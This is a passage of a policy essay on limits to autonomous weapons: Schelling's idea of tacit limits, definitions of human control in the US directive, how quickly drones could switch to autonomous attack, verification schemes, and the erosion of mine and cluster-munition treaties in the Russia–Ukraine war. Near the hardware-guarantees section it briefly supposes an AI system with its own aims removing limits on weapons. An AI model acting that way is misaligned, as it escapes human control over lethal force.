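5. A limit that differs from the alternatives only in degree does not stand out, and a side that goes slightly past it has no obvious place to stop.

A tacit limit therefore has to differ in kind from the alternatives. Retreating troops can make a stand at a river, because both armies can see why the retreat would stop there. If the troops stop at an arbitrary point in a field, the enemy will expect them to keep retreating.

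The two sides could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer than a complete ban, but a complete ban needed no explanation, and neither side could have known which of the narrower rules the other had in mind.

Schelling also proposed a thought experiment in which several people each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons without consulting the others, and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that anyone who chose a complicated limit would match few of the others, if any. If the same people had to write a rule for autonomous weapons, many might write "no killer robots", but they would probably disagree about what counts as one.

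Schelling thought his theory showed where enemies might find a limit, but not how likely they were to find one. Armies also had several other reasons not to use gas. Detailed rules can also last if governments write them before a war. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces passages from Schelling's later book, *Arms and Influence*. In one, Schelling notes that many countries kept to the detailed Geneva rules on prisoners to a remarkable extent in the Second World War, because they shared an interest in doing so and the text already existed. Governments have no such text on human control, so in a war they would have to rely on whatever line already stands out.

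### What three formulas forbid

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", forbids very little. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office drafted the 2023 directive, imagines a commander who sends uncrewed aircraft to find and attack enemy bombers without further human direction. He considers the commander's order enough human judgment because the commander remains accountable for the result.

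An enemy could not see a breach of this standard, because the breach would be a careless decision inside an American headquarters. Even Pentagon lawyers might disagree about whether a breach had occurred.

Many campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", by which they usually mean that the person in charge must know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack, and must have time to stop it. That would forbid a drone that searches for targets for hours while out of contact with its operator, but it leaves open how much knowledge is enough. According to Horowitz, the US government has consistently opposed the phrase because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell. Investigators could not establish a breach without the operator's orders and a record of what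 the operator saw, and no government would give those to its enemy during a war.

Other campaigners want to ban machines from selecting human targets. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a ban, excludes anti-missile defences in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) because their targets are missiles. This rule is the closest to "no gas" because it does not depend on a word like "appropriate" or "meaningful".

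However, it is unclear whether a tank with a crew counts as a human target. If only people on foot count, autonomous weapons could sink an entire fleet without breaking the ban. If crews count too, the ban covers most of the targets an army would want to attack. Survivors could report that a drone had attacked people, but could seldom tell whether software had chosen the targets.

### One drone with six degrees of human control

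Suppose a brigade has a drone that carries a warhead and explodes on impact. The table lists six ways to use it and how the 2023 US Department of Defense directive would classify each.

| What a person does | What the machine decides | Class under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Guides the drone to impact | Nothing about the target | None: the directive excludes manually guided munitions |
| Picks one tank, then loses the link | How to reach that tank | Semi-autonomous |
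| Picks one formation of tanks | Which tank in the formation to hit | Semi-autonomous: a particular formation is a "specific target group" |
| Picks a model of tank | Which tank of that model to hit | Autonomous: a type of target is not a "specific target group" |
| Draws an area and sets a time window | Which enemy vehicle in the area to hit | Autonomous |
| Hands target choice to command software | Which target to attack, and with which drone | Unclear |

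The most important legal boundary runs between choosing a formation and choosing a model of tank, because only the second normally requires senior review.

Command software is harder to classify. The directive defines an operator as a person, so when software picks a drone's target, no operator has selected it, and the drone and software together look like an autonomous weapon. But officials could argue that the drone alone selects nothing and that the software falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. If an officer clicked to accept each target, officials could call the whole arrangement semi-autonomous.

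A brigade under jamming would see each of these changes as a small repair. At first its operators steer every drone by radio, but the enemy cuts the link during the last few hundred metres. So the brigade lets each drone finish its dive on its own at the tank its operator has already picked, and few people would object. The enemy then jams a wider area, so operators lose contact before they can pick out a single tank and start choosing a whole column instead.

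When the column scatters into a wood, drones arrive at an empty road. The brigade lets them attack any nearby tank of that model, since only the enemy uses it. The enemy switches to trucks and older vehicles, so the brigade stops specifying a model and marks out an area that it believes civilians have left. Soon several drones are hitting the same truck while others find nothing. The staff cannot divide up the targets fast enough, so they let software do it.

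The brigade crossed the directive's boundary when the enemy caused the column to scatter, which the operators may not have noticed. Nobody in the brigade had decided to give up human control. Tan describes a similar case, in which a swarm sets out to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have dispersed by the time the swarm arrives, and he is unsure whether the drones are allowed to search for them one by one.

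The three formulas would stop the brigade at different points. It could satisfy "appropriate levels of human judgment" throughout, as long as a commander had good grounds for each order. "Meaningful human control" would probably rule out the later steps, but people would argue about which ones. A ban on machines selecting human targets would stop the brigade when its operators began choosing a column instead of a single tank, but only if tank crews count as human targets. Otherwise, the ban would never stop it from attacking vehicles.

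### The dispute over definitions

In their CSIS proposal to bring command software under the directive, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande point out that the current definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether the system selects and engages targets, not on what it is made of. Software that picks a target and sends a drone to hit it does the same thing. They would therefore apply the definition to "any agent" that can do this without a human operator, whether it is part of a munition or commands one.

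They argue that the United States should start experimenting with these systems now, partly because Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in combat. Their definition would remove most of the doubt about command software. But they also want the directive to cover a much broader category, any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include software that decides which road a scout drone watches, even though it never selects a target. Covering such software might improve testing, but it would make the line harder to recognise.

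Tan's narrower update, published on the website Just Security, would keep the existing categories but explain how tightly bounded a target group must be and which category covers AI agents that plan operations. He also stresses that a weapon's abilities don't determine how much control people have over it. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve the attack.

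Tan's proposal would help the brigade sooner, because the brigade's first legal problem is the scattered column. The Pentagon could decide, for example, that a formation stops being a specific target group an hour after anyone last saw it together. Officers could easily follow that rule, but Schelling expected this kind of limit to fail between enemies, because a unit that needed 70 minutes would see nothing special about 60. Bondar and Mande's proposal matters more for a large force that already uses software to assign its drones.

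Neither proposal would give an enemy a line it could recognise. The White House order to review the directive every year may make such a line harder to establish. Annual reviews let officials keep up with the technology, but Schelling thought limits gained much of their authority from tradition, and a definition that may change every year has little time to become a tradition.

### Is there a bright line?

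The physicist Mark Gubrud thinks the line is clear, and calls lethal autonomy a "bright red line" in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* He argues that most people already agree machines should not decide to kill, and believes governments can assert this principle without proving it scientifically or legally. He adds that if governments cannot agree on a simple ban, they are even less likely to agree on complicated safeguards.

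Schelling's work on nuclear weapons gives this view some support. By 1960 the smallest nuclear weapons had effects similar to those of ordinary artillery. Schelling thought a complete ban on using nuclear weapons stood out more because no particular size was an obvious place to stop. He attributed the difference between nuclear and other weapons to tradition and shared expectation, since their physical effects no longer explained it. Campaigners could similarly argue that a ban everyone recognises matters more than an exact measure of how much autonomy is too much.

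A ban on all autonomy in weapons would be unworkable because it would require a person to guide every munition to impact, and navies have used torpedoes that home in on their targets since the Second World War. A rule that a person must pick each individual target would be almost as simple as "no gas", but armed forces already use weapons that would break it. The Phalanx gun and the Harpy drone have selected their own targets for decades, and the directive lets an operator choose a whole formation as the target. Schelling warned that the inhibition on using nuclear weapons in a limited war might disappear after their first use.

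Gubrud's criticism of the directive also shows how hard the line is to draw. He describes the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon that searches a wide area and uses its own computers to tell enemy ships from civilian ones. The Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous, but Gubrud considers it fully autonomous when it decides which signals come from a valid target. Two governments could promise that people will select targets, disagree about whether this missile keeps that promise, and each believe the other was cheating.

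Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann have suggested using cryptography to prove that a person was in control. A weapon might store each attack order with an unforgeable digital signature. Investigators could use such records after a war, but to use them during one, a government would have to show its enemy how it operated. A valid signature would also prove only that somebody had approved the attack, not that they had looked at the target. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists other methods, including intrusive inspections and limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight or payload. Those limits are easier to check, but a small drone may be just as autonomous as a large one.

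Human control comes in degrees, so a general line around it probably won't hold. This is less of a problem for narrower limits, which governments may also find easier to accept. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that treating a ban as the only success can hide how much states already agree on.

### Narrower lines

The clearest candidate is a rule that only a person may decide to launch nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, which Horowitz quotes, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. America and China both affirmed human control over that decision in 2024. Governments already treat nuclear weapons differently from other weapons, few states have them, and a launch order is a rare decision that leaders expect to make themselves. A government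 that let a machine give the order would gain little time and risk its own destruction.

The Soviet Union came close to this line in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. If the leadership had been cut off and sensors had detected nuclear explosions, a small crew in a bunker could have ordered a launch. Its designers had considered a fully automatic version but kept the crew. An enemy could not have verified that the crew was still required, so the restraint depended on Soviet leaders' own fear of an accidental launch. Requiring a human decision does less to ensure that the information behind it is reliable. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system would still decide, but might have no time to check the warning.

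A second possible rule would forbid weapons from selecting people on foot as targets but let them select ships, aircraft and vehicles. The directive's defensive exemptions already distinguish between people and equipment. Horowitz thinks it is easier to show that software can recognise enemy ships and planes than to show that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. Armed forces might therefore lose less by accepting this rule.

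Two existing bans offer some guidance. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the success of the ban on blinding lasers partly to its narrow scope. The ban prohibits lasers that blind people permanently but allows those that dazzle them temporarily, so armies can still disable an enemy. The landmine treaty is less encouraging. It bans mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles, and several countries that feared a Russian attack left it. A ban on autonomous attacks on people would similarly hamper an army fighting mainly against infantry.

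Governments could make either rule more likely to hold by announcing it before a war, even if their rivals refused to sign. In one of Schelling's bargaining games, two players won only if they chose the same letter. Once one player suggested a letter, the other had good reason to choose it, even without agreeing to it, because no other letter stood out. Enemies looking for a limit in the first days of a war might likewise turn to one that diplomats had already proposed in Geneva.

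A limit based on place would be the easiest to monitor. Schelling noted that rivers and coastlines make good limits because both sides can see them. In a war at sea, two powers might refrain from sending uncrewed weapons across each other's coasts. Each would know within hours if the other had broken the rule, because wreckage on land would show where a drone had struck, even if it did not show whether a human had chosen the target. But both sides could keep this rule while letting their drones choose every target at sea.

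## How fast could a military switch to autonomous operation?

The crews of some warships can change a setting to let the ship's defences fire without human approval. If a drone has a similar mode, and engineers have already tested it, a military could probably let the drone attack without approval within hours of deciding to. If it has no such mode, adding one might take months, and a rushed version might attack the wrong things. An enemy would have trouble telling how ready a force was to switch, or whether it had already switched.

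### Weapons with more than one mode

To attack a target, a person or a computer has to detect it, identify it, decide to attack it and fire. Software can do each step, and designers can make it pause at any of them to wait for a person. To remove the pause for a person to choose the target, a military may need a new version of the software, different mission settings, or one selection on an operator's screen. If the weapon can already operate with or without that pause, an order may be all that keeps a person in the decision.

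American warships have been able to fire weapons automatically for decades. The Ship Self-Defense System combines data from a ship's sensors, ranks the threats and assigns weapons to them. It then recommends an attack to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself, according to a US Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. On ships with the larger Aegis system, operators can write rules in advance for how the computer should treat any target that meets certain conditions, such as approaching below a given height and above a given speed. The operators exercise their judgment when they write the rule, perhaps hours before the computer applies it.

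Commanders decide when to allow automatic firing. One setting in FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, a Navy training slide from the 1990s, left automatic tracking and engagement to "command discretion".

Some drones, reportedly including the Altius, offer a similar choice. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, shows how hard it can be to establish which mode a force used. According to Tan, its manufacturer says a human operator carries out its strikes. In 2021 a United Nations report alleged that Kargu-2s in Libya had hunted retreating soldiers without a data link to an operator. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) recounts that the head of Turkey's defence procurement denied this but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. Analysts still disagree about what happened.

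### How Directive 3000.09 treats a second mode

The US Department of Defense normally requires senior review of weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which "they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Because the exemption depends on intention, a drone with a camera and processor good enough to choose its own targets could apparently skip the review if the plan was for an operator to choose them.

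If a wartime commander wanted to change that plan, the drone would first need senior review, as an approved autonomous weapon does after a substantial change. Engineers would also have to test the new behaviour. The directive refers to a weapon's "operating states", which might include searching, waiting for approval and attacking, and to a matrix showing how it can move between them. If a programmer let a drone go straight from "target found" to "attacking", when previously it could only go to "waiting for approval", the code might be short, but changing the matrix may mean testing the whole weapon again in realistic conditions. Each new state also needs its own tests.

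These rules slow improvised changes much more than planned ones. If a two-mode drone has already passed both reviews, a commander can use its autonomous mode on the first day of a war, without further approval from Washington, for the missions and targets that the reviewers approved. The Pentagon could waive the review for a drone that has not passed.

### How long it took to leave other restraints

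The table compares this switch with earlier cases. The comparison is inexact because the historical times cover different kinds of work, and the times for changes to human control are estimated from what each change would involve rather than measured.

| Restraint | What a military needs in order to leave it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on battleships | A new ship, such as Japan's Yamato | Four years from the start of building to service |
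| Sparing cities | Bombers, crews and suitable tactics | Many months to train new crews; about seven weeks for LeMay to redirect the force he took over |
| Prize rules for submarines | An order, then captains able to carry it out | Hours for the American order; almost two years to carry it out well |
| Human control, where weapons have a tested autonomous mode | An order and a change of setting | Seconds to hours |
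| Human control, where weapons have the hardware but no tested mode | New software, tests and training | Days if the military skips most tests; otherwise months |
| Human control, where weapons lack the sensors or computer | New or rebuilt weapons | Months to years |

The American submarine force switched quickly but took much longer to become effective, so the fastest switching times can be misleading. A drone force might likewise switch to autonomous operation in an afternoon and then spend months learning to do it well.

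### What could slow the switch

The best reason to doubt a fast switch is that AI software is hard to test. Developers have good reason to retrain a weapon's software on fresh data from the front, because the enemy keeps changing its vehicles and camouflage. But Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that even small changes to the training data can alter a large model's behaviour in important ways that are hard to interpret. Testing one version can also take longer than building the next, so software may be out of date by the time it has been tested. Cutting paperwork would not solve this. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and military advisers inside defence companies so that review can run alongside development.

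A desperate army could skip the tests, but its own troops would then discover the faults in combat. Its drones might recognise tanks in summer fields but miss them under snow, or attack captured enemy vehicles that friendly soldiers were driving.

Some weapons also lack the equipment to operate autonomously. A cheap drone may carry little more than a camera, a radio and explosives, and rely on its pilot to recognise the target. If it lacks the processor to do this itself, a software update won't be enough. In the CSIS proposal to widen the directive, Bondar and Mande write that no country has yet fielded a drone that can plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it entirely by itself, though Russia has come closest. The directive's standard is less strict, and the Harpy drone has met it for decades.

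Crews are another obstacle, because they have to know what the weapon will do in each mode and when to distrust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and friendly fire made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's engagements. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the two incidents to a mix of human and machine failures. According to later accounts of the second incident, a headquarters told a battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If a military switched thousands of weapons to a new mode overnight, its soldiers would have many chances to make this kind of mistake.

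### What recent AI progress has changed

AI progress has helped most with recognising targets. Bondar and Mande reported in 2026 that automatic target recognition and help with navigation were already routine in Ukraine. An autonomous mode could use the same cameras and processors as these functions, so as more drones carry them, fewer will need rebuilding before a switch.

Writing the software is also becoming easier. Kallenborn noted in 2025 that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists had built paintball guns that aimed and fired by themselves. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's procedures for developing "Accelerated Mission Software" with AI assistance took effect on 8 September 2026.

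Testing has not kept up with faster programming. Wood and Hamilton still described testing as a fundamental problem in September 2026, and the problem may get worse as faster programming gives testers more versions to check. Better AI also does little to help soldiers learn when to trust a weapon. Recent progress has therefore made it much quicker to give a drone an autonomous mode but has done less to make that mode safe to use, a risk that a government losing a war might accept.

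### Why an enemy could miss the switch

Inspectors who enforce nuclear treaties can count missiles and measure radioactive material. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI, but their methods can't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

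Armies would also resist letting a rival read the software, because the code might show which decoys fool a drone or which signals make it break off an attack. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously, because an update after the inspection could enable it to do so.

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) studied 128 arms agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. The lack of oversight matters less when violations are obvious, as with a gas attack.

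Altmann and Gubrud, who both support a ban, would therefore use their cryptographic records to check attacks afterwards. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Recorders at the control station and on the weapon store what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the time of the attack.
2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
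3. The control station sends its code to the weapon straight after the attack. If the weapon has stored that code, a working link must have existed.
4. An international organisation collects the codes, while each military keeps its own records.
5. Months later, when the records no longer help an enemy, the organisation asks for some of them and calculates the codes again. If they match, nobody has changed the records.

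The organisation could investigate attacks chosen at random or those that looked suspicious. Militaries already record many remotely controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be small. However, the scheme depends on the communications link that an enemy would try to jam. If a drone lost contact while diving at a tank its operator had chosen, the military might be unable to prove that it had obeyed the rule. Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack would need a different procedure. Altmann also acknowledges that researchers have not yet systematically studied how states might cheat.

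Kallenborn would rely more on a drone's wreckage and behaviour. The drone was probably autonomous if it had no means of receiving commands, and probably not if it had no AI chip. Reactions too fast for a person, or hundreds of drones adapting together, would also suggest autonomy. But a military drone may encrypt or destroy its data, and drones following preprogrammed routes can resemble a coordinated swarm. A drone with both an AI chip and a radio is the hardest case, because it could have attacked autonomously or under human control.

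Another proposal is to build the check into the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure hardware might one day show how a drone makes its decisions. If the hardware could only report on the drone, a government could stop the reports and break its promise at any moment. Hardware that physically enforced a rule would be more useful, including to the government that owned the drones. The paper warns that whoever controls the AI systems of a largely automated military would in effect control the country. If software could not override the rule, it would be harder for a hacker, a mutinous officer or an AI system with its own aims to remove the limits on the weapons.

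### How suspicion could end the restraint

*AI Verification* (2021) quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who held that verification should reveal a serious violation "in time to respond effectively". Altmann's scheme delays the release of records, so it would fail that test in the first week of a war. The records could still expose cheating later, and a government that expected an investigation might be more careful.

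Until then, each side would have to guess whether the other had switched. Suppose a navy values mutual restraint at 2 points, because it avoids accidents and unwanted escalation, but expects to lose 8 points if it holds back while the enemy does not. If *p* is the chance that the enemy has switched, holding back is worthwhile only when 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 8*p*, that is, when *p* is below 20 per cent. In this invented example, the navy could give up human control while believing that its enemy had probably kept it. Knowing that the enemy could switch unseen would be enough, even if the enemy had not switched and did not want to.

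Altmann similarly argues that under arms treaties in general, fear of secret cheating can push honest governments to cheat. Such suspicion could weaken reciprocity before anyone had broken a rule.

A fast switch could also make restraint safer. A country that fell behind in battleships needed years to catch up, so waiting was too risky. A navy that can switch to autonomous operation in minutes can keep human control for longer, because it can copy the enemy soon after noticing that the enemy has switched. This works only if the navy notices in time and survives the first attack. Those conditions might hold in a slow campaign against supply ships, where it matters little if one drone loses its target. The navy would be much less willing to wait if the first sign of a switch might be a hundred drones closing on an aircraft carrier.

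## What has the Russia–Ukraine war done to weapons commitments?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the best recent test of how well promises about weapons hold up in a long, intense war. Ukraine believes it is fighting to survive, and several of Russia's other neighbours fear they could be next, though this is not a war between great powers. Since the invasion, five states have left a treaty that bans a type of weapon, and Ukraine has declared that it will not apply such a treaty until the war is over. Both armies have also automated more of how their drones find and hit targets, which no treaty forbids.

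### American shells and mines

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens of small bombs, some of which fail to explode and may kill someone years later. More than 110 states have joined a 2008 convention that bans these weapons, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not. Russia fired them from the first days of the invasion, and Ukraine used some from its own stocks.

American law bars the export of cluster munitions if more than 1 per cent of their small bombs fail to explode. In July 2023 President Biden overrode that limit, using a power reserved for vital national security reasons, and sent Ukraine artillery shells with a failure rate that the Pentagon put at up to 2.35 per cent. His officials said Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells and factories needed time to make more. Ukraine promised in writing not to fire the shells into Russia or at populated urban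 areas, and to record where it used them. Although the United States was not fighting in the war, its president set aside a statutory limit because a partner was short of ammunition.

Biden also departed from his policy on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. In June 2022 he had committed the United States not to develop, produce or acquire such mines, and to export them only in narrow circumstances, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. In November 2024 he agreed to send some to Ukraine, and approved a second batch 12 days later. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that this broke a 32-year American moratorium on exports. Officials said that Russia had begun to attack with small groups of soldiers on foot, and that Ukraine needed a way to slow them. President Zelensky called the mines "very important", while other members of the treaty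 banning them said that Ukraine would directly violate it by accepting them, as Dawn reported.

In a memo of 2 December 2025, Pete Hegseth, head of the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War), announced that President Trump had rescinded Biden's policy on mines (Department of War, 2025). Hegseth asked for a new policy within 90 days and issued interim rules that set no geographic limits on the use of mines. Under these rules, regional commanders could approve their use in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and tell the secretary afterwards. By July 2026 the army was testing an autonomous version of its Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres, according to *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026).

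Hegseth kept several limits, however. American forces may use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup deactivation feature. The forces must also record minefields and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Some of these rules come from a protocol on mines that the United States has accepted under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so a new administration could not cancel them by memo. The 30-day limit is stricter than the protocol requires, which suggests that the Pentagon also saw some value in restraint for its own sake. If the Pentagon cancelled Directive 3000.09, by contrast, only the general law of war would still limit autonomous weapons.

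### Leaving before the war starts

Governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. It prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. Russia and the United States never joined. Russia's western neighbours joined gradually, according to a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026). Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined in the next two years, and Finland and Poland followed in 2012.

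In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said they "unanimously recommend" leaving the landmine treaty, according to the Counter-IED Report's *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty*. Stohl, an arms control specialist at the Stimson Center, says they want to have every tool available against Russian aggression. Soon afterwards, Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Lithuania, the only one of the five that had joined the convention on cluster munitions, had by then left that convention. Its government had argued that the country could not safely give up an effective weapon while Russia was using it.

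| State | Weapon | Formal notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Anti-personnel mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Anti-personnel mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Anti-personnel mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | Anti-personnel mines | 18 July 2025, for a suspension | Treaty members reject it |

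The mine treaty's exit rule helps explain the timing, because it gives a country that fears war a reason to leave early. As under the 1980 convention, a state that is in an armed conflict when its notice runs out stays bound until the conflict ends, but the mine treaty's notice period is only six months (Human Rights Watch, 2025). If Russia had attacked Estonia in November 2025, five months after Estonia gave notice, Estonia would have had to fight the whole war without anti-personnel mines or break the treaty.

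The five states were still at peace but preparing for war when they followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines after leaving, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. All five promised to obey the law of war and keep supporting mine clearance.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave in the same way. On 15 July 2025 its parliament voted to suspend the treaty, with 299 of the 334 members present in favour and none against. Three days later the government notified the United Nations, citing Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes releases a state from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances.

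Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, defend the suspension in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). Ukraine reported cutting its stock of mines from about 5.6 million in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, while it was already fighting Russian-backed forces. After 2022, Russia used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine against it. Ukraine also cited what it described as a Russian intention to destroy Ukrainians as a nation, and the failure of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had given it security assurances. The government chose suspension because it intended to return to the treaty after the war. The lawyers add that Russian troops will lay mines without keeping records wherever they advance, so Ukraine's refusal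 to use mines may not spare civilians from them.

Human Rights Watch answers that states wrote the treaty for war. They applied it "under any circumstances" and barred withdrawal during a conflict, so Ukraine knew when it joined that the ban would bind it in any war, whoever started it. Human Rights Watch also argues that, under Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, the rule Ukraine used does not cover the outbreak of hostilities. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* warns that accepting a suspension would have given countries a way out of their obligations in wartime.

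The objectors have the better legal argument, because the bar on wartime withdrawal would mean little if a state could suspend the treaty instead. Even Zavorotko and Plotnikov accept that an ordinary war would not justify suspension. Their practical point, that no court is available to decide the matter, is harder to answer. The treaty's members met in Geneva in December 2025 and affirmed that it does not allow suspension, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). They called on Ukraine to "further engage". The International Campaign to Ban Landmines complained in its *Statement on Compliance* (2025) that Ukraine did not attend.

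The ruling did not keep mines off the battlefield either. UN News (2025) reported indications that Ukraine had used new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones. A year later, Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine had been using them, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukrainian forces also reportedly fired mines by rocket around the occupied city of Izium in 2022, and Ukraine said it was investigating the reports.

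This record fits Alexander Downes's view that long wars of attrition wear down restraint, though the Izium reports suggest that some units may have broken the ban in the first year. It also shows that a government can break a treaty and still care about it. If Ukraine had been indifferent to the ban, it would not have gone to parliament, written to the United Nations and promised to return to the treaty.

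### How many stayed?

The mine treaty had 166 members in December 2025. Five have since left and Lebanon has joined, leaving 162, including Ukraine. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined earlier in 2025, the first new members since 2017. Austria, Belgium, Colombia, Norway and Switzerland formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty, and Ireland sent its objection directly to Kyiv. Several of these governments otherwise support Ukraine in the war but were willing to criticise it to protect the treaty.

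Most of the 162 do not expect an invasion, however, and give up little by keeping the ban. The countries next to Russia are a better test. Excluding Belarus, which is Russia's ally, seven members of the treaty had a land border with Russia in 2022. Five of them left, Ukraine declared a suspension, and only Norway kept all its obligations. Its foreign minister argued that if countries like his weakened their commitment, armed groups elsewhere would find it easier to use mines again.

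The restraints on the most feared weapons have held up better. Russia has made nuclear threats but has not used a nuclear weapon. The record on chemical agents is worse. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids even tear gas as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers under gas attack cannot be sure what they are breathing and may retaliate with something deadlier. In May 2024 the US State Department concluded that Russia had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their positions. International inspectors later found a type of tear gas in samples from the Ukrainian front, though their task did not include determining who had used it.

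In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russia was using such agents more and more. The Dutch defence minister linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to them. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons. There is no good evidence that either side has used mustard gas or nerve agents on the battlefield. If the Western governments are right, Russia has eroded the part of the ban that was easiest to erode, by using agents that soldiers may regard as less serious than poison gas, and has so far observed the rest.

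### How jamming changed the drones

Drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. A typical attack with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to strike. This nominally gives people close control over the attack, but that control depends on a radio link that the enemy is trying to cut.

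The pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer near the target broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry the video and the pilot's commands. It works best at the end of the flight, when the drone is close to the jammer, far from its pilot, and often behind trees or hills that block the signal. Many drones therefore missed after flying most of the way without trouble.

Engineers on both sides responded with terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and a small computer on the drone follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link then fails. In an earlier CSIS report, from March 2025, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this sort of autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That year Auterion, a drone software company, agreed to supply Ukraine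 with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

A pilot with a blurred picture may not find the vehicle in time to mark it, so developers also trained software on combat video to pick out likely targets. At first the software only drew a box on the screen, which the pilot could accept or ignore. But a drone with both functions has most of what it needs to attack without a pilot. If it were also instructed to hit the first tank it recognised, it would be an autonomous weapon system under the US definition. The brigade in the earlier example of six uses for one drone went through much the same steps.

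Jamming also led to an invention that protects human control. In 2024 Russian units began flying large numbers of drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them, and Ukraine followed. Radio jammers cannot affect a signal inside a fibre, so the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. The spool is heavy, and the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. But with fibre, armies under heavy jamming do not always have to choose between losing the drone and letting it pick its own target. Both sides adopted fibre because it worked, and they would presumably drop it if autonomous drones worked better.

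### Who decides on the strike?

Ukrainian officials and manufacturers usually say that a person still makes the decision to attack, but the government has not presented this as a permanent limit. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, who then ran Ukraine's drone programme as a minister and became defence minister three years later, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous attack drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Russia still wants each state to choose its own form of control. Neither position would require an army to stop using drones that select their own targets.

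The public evidence of what the drones do is patchy, and much of it comes from people who are selling something or accusing an enemy. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. During Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, pilots flew the drones remotely, and Ukraine's security service said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. That September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to coordinate small groups of drones. The drones set the timing of their strikes themselves, but a person had to authorise the attack.

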